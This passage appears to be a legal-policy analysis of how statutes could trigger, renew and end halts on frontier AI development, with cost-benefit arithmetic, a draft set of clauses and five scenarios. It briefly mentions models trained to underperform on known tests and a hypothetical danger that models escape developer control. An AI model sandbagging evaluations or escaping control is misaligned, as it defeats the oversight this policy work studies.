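A numerical trigger still depends on judgment, but at an earlier stage, when someone produces the number. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had about as clear a trigger as a law can have, a deficit in dollars. Two offices still had to estimate it, and the Supreme Court found that the Comptroller General exercised independent judgment in reviewing their work. An AI score depends just as heavily on judgment, because it varies with who designs the tasks, how long the model may work on them and what tools it gets. Companies can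 also train a model to do badly on a known test, and a fixed test can become useless as quickly as the payments statistics behind section 122 did.

An official exercising judgment can take all this into account, but also has room to find whatever is convenient. Congress could combine judgment with a numerical threshold. If a model crossed the published threshold, the secretary would have five days to certify or to publish reasons for not doing so. The secretary could also certify below the threshold, with an explanation of what the test had missed. This would weaken the bias toward doing nothing, because the secretary would have to sign and explain any refusal.

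### When a halt is worth its cost

The earlier formula did not show the length of the halt separately. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss a halt would avoid, *c* the daily cost of the halt and *T* its length in days. A halt is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *T*,

which is the same as

*p* > *cT* / (*rL*).

This agrees with the earlier formula if *F*, the cost of a needless halt, is *cT*, and *M*, the net cost of failing to halt, is *rL* − *cT*.

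The second column below assumes, for illustration, that a halt costs $1 billion a day and would avoid half of a $1 trillion loss. The threshold is then *T*/500. The other columns each change one assumption.

| Length of halt | *L* = $1 trillion, *r* = 0.5 | *L* = $10 trillion, *r* = 0.5 | *L* = $1 trillion, *r* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 days | 9 percent | 0.9 percent | 45 percent |
| 90 days | 18 percent | 1.8 percent | 90 percent |
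| 365 days | 73 percent | 7.3 percent | Never worth it |

On the first set of values, the Secretary in the earlier example, who put the danger at 12.4 percent, could justify 45 days but not 90. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will use a far larger *L* and find almost any halt worthwhile, while someone who thinks a halt would merely move the work abroad will use a small *r* and find almost none worthwhile. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that the two sides should be arguing about *L* and *r*.

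The FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe. If a halt were certain to prevent half of that loss and cost $11 million a day, it would stop being worthwhile after about 45 days. The bill allows orders against one feature of one model, which might cost that little, but a halt on the whole industry would cost far more. A statute for general halts therefore needs a much larger minimum harm in its trigger.

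#### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that *r* depends on *T*. If developers need six months to fix a problem, *r* could be close to zero for a 45-day halt that nobody renews. The daily cost can change too. It may be low in the first weeks, while companies keep selling their existing models, and rise as delays to products and medical research accumulate.

The formula also leaves out what rivals do during the halt and how a false alarm makes the next warning less credible. It assumes the official is honest, but a President can choose a high *p* to hurt a particular company or a low *p* for fear of a fall in the stock market.

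#### Why renewal should need more evidence

Some of what the formula omits strengthens the case for a low standard at the start. A short halt gives investigators time to learn more. Suppose the Secretary begins at 12.4 percent and orders tests that would confirm a real danger 80 percent of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 20 percent of the time. If the tests confirm the danger, its probability rises to

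(0.124 × 0.8) / (0.124 × 0.8 + 0.876 × 0.2) = 36 percent.

If they do not, it falls to about 3 percent. Under the first set of values, extending the halt by another 90 days requires 18 percent, so the halt should continue after the first result and end after the second. If the statute had required 18 percent from the start, the halt would never have begun, and a company could have finished a dangerous run during the tests.

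A further term may also avoid less of the loss than the first. If it would avoid 30 percent instead of 50, the threshold for 90 days rises from 18 to 30 percent. The model contains only one loss, so successive terms cannot avoid more than 100 percent of it in total. An official who claims 50 percent for every term is double-counting by the third. Each renewal finding should therefore state how much more of the loss the next term would avoid.

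A higher standard for renewal could still end a halt too soon if the danger is real but hard to test. Congress can make this less likely by requiring more evidence of the danger without requiring certainty that it will happen. For the first 45 days, the certifier might need only reasonable grounds to believe that the risk exceeds a stated level. To renew the halt, the certifier might have to find this more likely than not, after tests by at least two teams.

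## A draft set of clauses tested on five situations

The table compares the laws and bills described so far. Congress could end any of the American measures by passing a new law, so the last column lists only the other ways a measure can end.

| Law or bill | Who certifies | Standard | First term | Who renews | If nobody acts | What else can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then written finding | 45 days, then 90 | The Secretary | Ends | The Secretary or a court |
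| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | Unlimited | Nobody | Continues | The Secretary or a court |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Nobody | None | Unlimited | Nobody | Continues | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (temporary pause) | Nobody | None | Until a new department has rules | Nobody | Continues | The department's rules |
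| National Emergencies Act | President | None | One year | The President | Ends | The President |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | President | None | 30 days | Congress | Ends | The President |
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | Secretary of Health and Human Services | The Secretary's judgment | 90 days | The Secretary | Ends | The Secretary |
| War Powers Resolution | Nobody | Forces in hostilities | 60 days | Congress | Ends | The President |
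| Trade Act, section 122 | President | Large and serious payments deficit | 150 days | Congress | Ends | The President or a court |
| Canada's Emergencies Act (public order) | Cabinet | Reasonable grounds | 30 days | Cabinet | Ends | Cabinet, either house or a court |
| South Africa's section 37 | President | Threat to the life of the nation | 21 days | National Assembly | Ends | The President or a court |
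| Nuclear test law of 1992 | Nobody | None | Unlimited | Nobody | Continues | A foreign test |

Eight of the twelve end if nobody acts. But in four of these, the people who declared the emergency can also renew it, so it rarely ends unless they want it to. Three of the four AI bills continue by default.

### An illustrative draft

The draft below borrows from several of these laws. It is an illustration in plain words, not bill language, and its numbers are placeholders.

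> 1. The Secretary of Commerce may order all developers to stop any or all of the following activities with models above the computing threshold: training, fine-tuning, deployment and internal use. The Secretary must have reasonable grounds to believe that continuing carries at least a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The halt begins when the Secretary publishes this preliminary finding, and lapses after 45 days.
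> 2. Developers have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule by day 40. The halt continues to day 90 if the Secretary finds in writing, after tests by two teams, that it is more likely than not that the risk is at least 10 percent. A new written finding on current evidence can continue it to day 180.
> 3. After day 180, a halt continues only if Congress extends it by joint resolution, for up to 180 days at a time. Any member can force a vote, nobody can filibuster or amend the resolution, and each house must vote at least 30 days before the halt would lapse. The same procedure applies to a resolution that ends a halt or blocks the Secretary from lifting one. If Congress physically cannot meet, the halt lasts until 30 days after it reconvenes.
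> 4. Every order must state what developers can do to end the halt. The Secretary must lift the halt when the risk falls below 10 percent, and must presume that it has if developers have met the stated criteria. Lifting takes effect 30 days after notice to Congress, or at once if the government's AI testing institute agrees in writing that the risk is below 10 percent.
> 5. Days under any halt based on substantially the same facts count toward the 180-day limit, whichever federal law the government uses.
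> 6. If a court strikes down any of these limits, the Secretary may not start a new halt. Existing halts end 30 days after the judgment becomes final, unless Congress extends them by joint resolution.
> 7. The end of a halt does not cancel penalties for earlier violations. If this statute expires, each existing halt may continue until its current term ends. Developers must preserve the weights and logs of halted models.
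> 8. If the parties to a named agreement call a halt, the Secretary must certify the call within five days unless the President sends Congress a signed objection. This halt lasts 180 days, and Congress may extend it for two years at a time. If the Secretary publishes a finding that another party has seriously broken the agreement, the halt ends 90 days later unless Congress continues it by joint resolution.

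The 10 percent level is just above the 9 percent at which a 45-day halt was worth its cost under the earlier illustrative values. The duty to preserve weights and logs comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives. Preserving them keeps the evidence available for testing and lets a company resume work quickly after a needless halt.

The voting rules follow the newest version of the emergency reform bill, the U.S. House's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), except that the draft forbids amendments. The bill gives a committee 10 calendar days to report a resolution before losing control of it. The Senate can then debate the resolution for up to 10 hours and the House for two, so Congress could probably finish within three weeks while in session. The bill also lets members amend the resolution to approve some emergency powers and reject others, which would help a member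 who supported a halt on training but not on deployment. The draft drops this option because the houses might make different changes and would then have to reconcile them before the halt lapsed.

The draft also omits an earlier suggestion for improving the ARTICLE ONE Act, which was to bar a new certification on the same facts only if either house had voted against renewal. A vote by one house would then take away a power the Secretary otherwise had, which *Chadha* probably forbids. The 180-day cap avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how either house votes.

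The vote counts below again assume that every member votes and that there are no ties.

### A real danger and a deadlocked Congress

Suppose tests suggest that the next generation of models could escape their developers' control, and the tests are right. The Secretary certifies on day 0 and upholds the halt after a hearing on day 40. A second team confirms the results, and written findings on days 45 and 90 extend the halt to day 180.

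By day 150, each house has to vote on an extension. The House approves it by 240 to 195, but the Senate rejects it by 52 to 48. The halt ends on day 180, although the President, the Secretary and most of the House want it to continue. Three more yes votes in the Senate would have extended it. If House or Senate leaders did not want a vote, a majority of their house could suspend the procedure, and the halt would still end on day 180.

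Developers could then restart almost immediately. If the halt interrupted a 100-day training run on its 90th day, the developer could finish the model by day 190. The Secretary could not halt the same activity again based on further evidence of the same danger. A new and different danger would start a new count, but it might appear only after the model was complete.

### A false alarm

Now suppose the danger is not real, and one team has misread a test. The Secretary puts the risk at 12.4 percent, as in the earlier example, and certifies on day 0. On day 25, a second team fails to reproduce the result, and the Secretary lowers the estimate to about 3 percent. The testing institute agrees in writing on day 27, and the halt ends that day. At the illustrative $1 billion a day used earlier, the mistake has cost $27 billion.

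Most of that time is spent waiting for the second test, so the draft should let the government order one immediately. The FRONTIER Act, also before the US House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary order a new audit of a very large developer at any time, including to check an earlier result.

Even if the Secretary does not want to admit a mistake, the halt lapses on day 45 unless the Secretary makes a written finding that lacks support from the tests. Developers could challenge such a finding in court. If the judge took 72 days to rule, the same time the trade court took after the section 122 surcharge began, the halt would end on day 117.

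Congress would probably be slower than the testers. It could end the halt with the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators if the President signed the resolution, or 290 and 67 if he vetoed it.

### A President who wants to continue against Congress

Suppose that on day 60, 245 representatives and 59 senators vote to end the halt, the same numbers that first voted to end the border emergency in 2019. The President vetoes the resolution. Supporters of the resolution are 45 representatives and eight senators short of an override, so the halt continues, and the Secretary makes a new finding on day 90.

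The halt ends on day 180 because the President now needs a majority in both houses to extend it. Either 218 representatives or 51 senators can refuse, and his opponents have more than enough votes in each house. The border emergency lasted 23 months despite two votes against it, whereas this halt ends four months after the first vote against it. A drafter who thinks four months is too long could move the limit from day 180 to day 90, but a justified halt would then also end sooner if Congress deadlocked.

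The President might turn to another law. In her Senate testimony, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, the Brennan Center's Elizabeth Goitein (2024) describes how President Obama used the September 11 emergency to expand a naval facility in Bahrain after Congress had withheld authorization. She supports bills that would bar a President from using emergency powers for something Congress has refused to authorize since the emergency began. The draft's cap would similarly limit a halt, because an order under the 1977 emergency law or an export-control letter would count toward the same 180 days. The cap would not cover an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted in June 2026.

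### A President who wants to end against Congress

Suppose Congress has extended a halt to day 360, and a new President who opposes it takes office on day 200. His Secretary notifies Congress that the risk has fallen below 10 percent. If the testing institute disagrees, the halt continues until day 230, which gives Congress 30 days to block the decision.

Suppose 250 representatives and 58 senators vote to keep the halt. The President vetoes their resolution, they are 40 representatives and nine senators short of an override, and the halt ends. He needed only 146 representatives or 34 senators to sustain the veto. If he had first replaced the institute's director with someone willing to sign, the halt could have ended on day 200. People who feared the restart probably could not sue.

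In the first six months, a President who wants to end a halt doesn't have to give notice, because the halt lapses if the Secretary declines to make the finding due on day 45 or day 90.

Congress could protect a later halt by stating in the extension resolution that only another law can end it early. The new President would then need the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators to end the halt before day 360. But the President in office at the time of the extension would have to sign that resolution, or Congress would have to override a veto. A halt that proved unnecessary would also be harder to stop.

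### A treaty partner that breaks the halt

Suppose the United States and China call a halt under an agreement, and on day 180 Congress extends the halt for two years. On day 400, American intelligence agencies find signs of a secret training run in China. American companies remain bound by the halt because a suspected breach does not release them under the draft, unlike a foreign nuclear test under the 1992 law.

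The Secretary publishes a finding of a serious breach on day 430, so the halt now ends on day 520 unless Congress continues it. Either 218 representatives or 51 senators can block a continuation. Passing one requires majorities in both houses and the President's signature, or 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto.

By day 520, the Chinese developer has had at least 120 days to train while American companies were halted. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, the delay could use up two-thirds of it. If Congress thought that too risky, it could shorten the 90 days, but diplomats would then have less time to persuade China to stop.

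A President who wanted to save the agreement could refuse to publish the finding. The halt would then continue to the end of its two-year term unless 290 representatives and 67 senators voted to end it. One who wanted to leave the agreement could publish a finding based on weak evidence, and companies eager to restart would have no reason to challenge it.

Congress could also respond to a breach without ending the halt. The data center moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate would ban exports of AI chips for data centers to countries without comparable laws. A similar ban on exports to a country that broke the agreement would pressure it, though less if it could make its own chips.

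### End by default or continue by default

Emergency-law reformers would prefer the draft's default, in which a halt ends unless Congress renews it. Goitein compares emergency powers to an advance medical directive, because Congress has to guess in advance what a President might need when there is no time to ask. She likens a President who uses those powers after Congress has said no to a doctor who follows a directive to withhold treatment while the patient is awake and asking to be saved.

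Reformers also worry that the person who declares an emergency gains power from it. By the Brennan Center's 2024 count, a national emergency makes 137 statutory powers available, and 99 of them require only the President's signature. Goitein cites reports that after the 2020 election, allies of President Trump urged him to use the 1977 emergency law to seize voting machines. An open-ended AI halt would similarly tempt a President to keep a critic's company closed and let a friend's reopen.

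Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* calls reversing the default a "simple flip". The idea has support in both parties. Eighteen Republican senators cosponsored the 2019 bill, and every Democrat on the committee that considered it voted for it.

Many advocates of an AI halt consider ending it too early worse than ending it too late. A company that loses six months can resume from its saved weights, but nobody can undo the creation of a system that has escaped human control. Sanders' data center bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. The bill also cites a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months. The later statement backed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio sets no period.

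Goitein responds to the risk of deadlock by arguing that Congress can act quickly in a true emergency. It passed the 342-page Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks. But Congress was reacting to a disaster, whereas an AI halt is supposed to prevent the first one, so members might have only disputed test results to persuade them. One senator's objection was also enough to end the chemical security program.

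The draft's guaranteed vote would probably have saved that program. With no filibuster, most failures to renew a halt would mean a majority in one house had voted against renewal or chosen not to vote. Reformers would call this a decision by Congress. Advocates of a halt would reply that 51 senators should not be able to make an irreversible decision for everyone else.

#### Where the two sides differ

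A version of the earlier arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real when the halt comes up for renewal. Let *q* be the chance that Congress lets a justified halt lapse, and *s* the chance that a needless halt continues if nobody has to renew it. *M* is the harm from ending a justified halt, and *F* is the harm from continuing a needless one. Continuing by default is better when

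*p* × *q* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *s* × *F*.

Suppose *M* is nineteen times *F*, *q* is 30 percent and *s* is 80 percent. If a needless halt would last another six months, continuing by default is better when *p* is above about 12 percent. If it would last 38 months, like the first gain-of-function pause, and its cost grew in proportion, *p* would have to be above 47 percent. In the earlier example, a confirming test raised the chance of a real danger to 36 percent, which falls between the two thresholds. The case for continuing by default therefore depends heavily on whether a needless halt would end reasonably soon without a deadline.

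*Chadha* probably rules out a compromise that would distinguish a decision from a deadlock by ending a halt if either house voted against it but continuing it if Congress failed to vote. Congress could lawfully set a longer limit for stronger evidence, such as 360 days instead of 180 if three independent teams confirmed the danger, because that limit would depend on the evidence and not on a vote.

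### A variant that continues until safety is shown

Advocates who want a halt to continue could replace the draft's rule for the period after day 180 with this one:

> After day 180, the halt continues until Congress ends it by joint resolution. A developer may restart earlier if two independent teams find that its model carries less than a 1 percent risk of the disaster described in clause 1. If the government has not published tests for this purpose by day 180, the teams must use the interim tests in this statute. Each house must vote every 180 days on whether to end the halt.

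The variant would also stop a halt under an agreement from ending automatically after a breach. The Secretary's duty to lift a halt when the risk fell below 10 percent would last only until day 180, and the cap on total days would no longer apply. The results in the five situations would then be as follows.

| Situation | Original draft | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real danger, deadlocked Congress | Ends on day 180 | Continues |
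| False alarm | Ends on day 27, or on day 45 if the Secretary makes no written finding | The same at first, but a mistake that survives to day 180 has no fixed end |
| President wants to continue | Ends on day 180 | Continues unless 290 representatives and 67 senators vote to end it |
| President wants to end | Ends on day 230 | Continues if 218 representatives or 51 senators refuse to end it |
| Treaty partner breaks the halt | Ends 90 days after the finding | Continues until Congress ends it |

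The variant solves the deadlock problem and prevents a President from ending a long halt alone. The President could still let a halt lapse on day 45 or day 90, because the variant takes effect only after day 180.

In return, a President with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators could keep a halt in force for his whole term, as long as no developer passed the tests. The ARTICLE ONE Act is meant to prevent that abuse. The tests would protect companies only if a safe model could pass them. Because evaluations are poor at proving that a model lacks an ability, a 1 percent limit might keep the halt in force long after the danger had passed. Officials who foresaw this would hesitate to certify in the first place.

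The variant would also be harder to enact. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center moratorium, which also has no end date, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to advance in either house. The midterm elections have since improved the sponsors' chances, but they would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.
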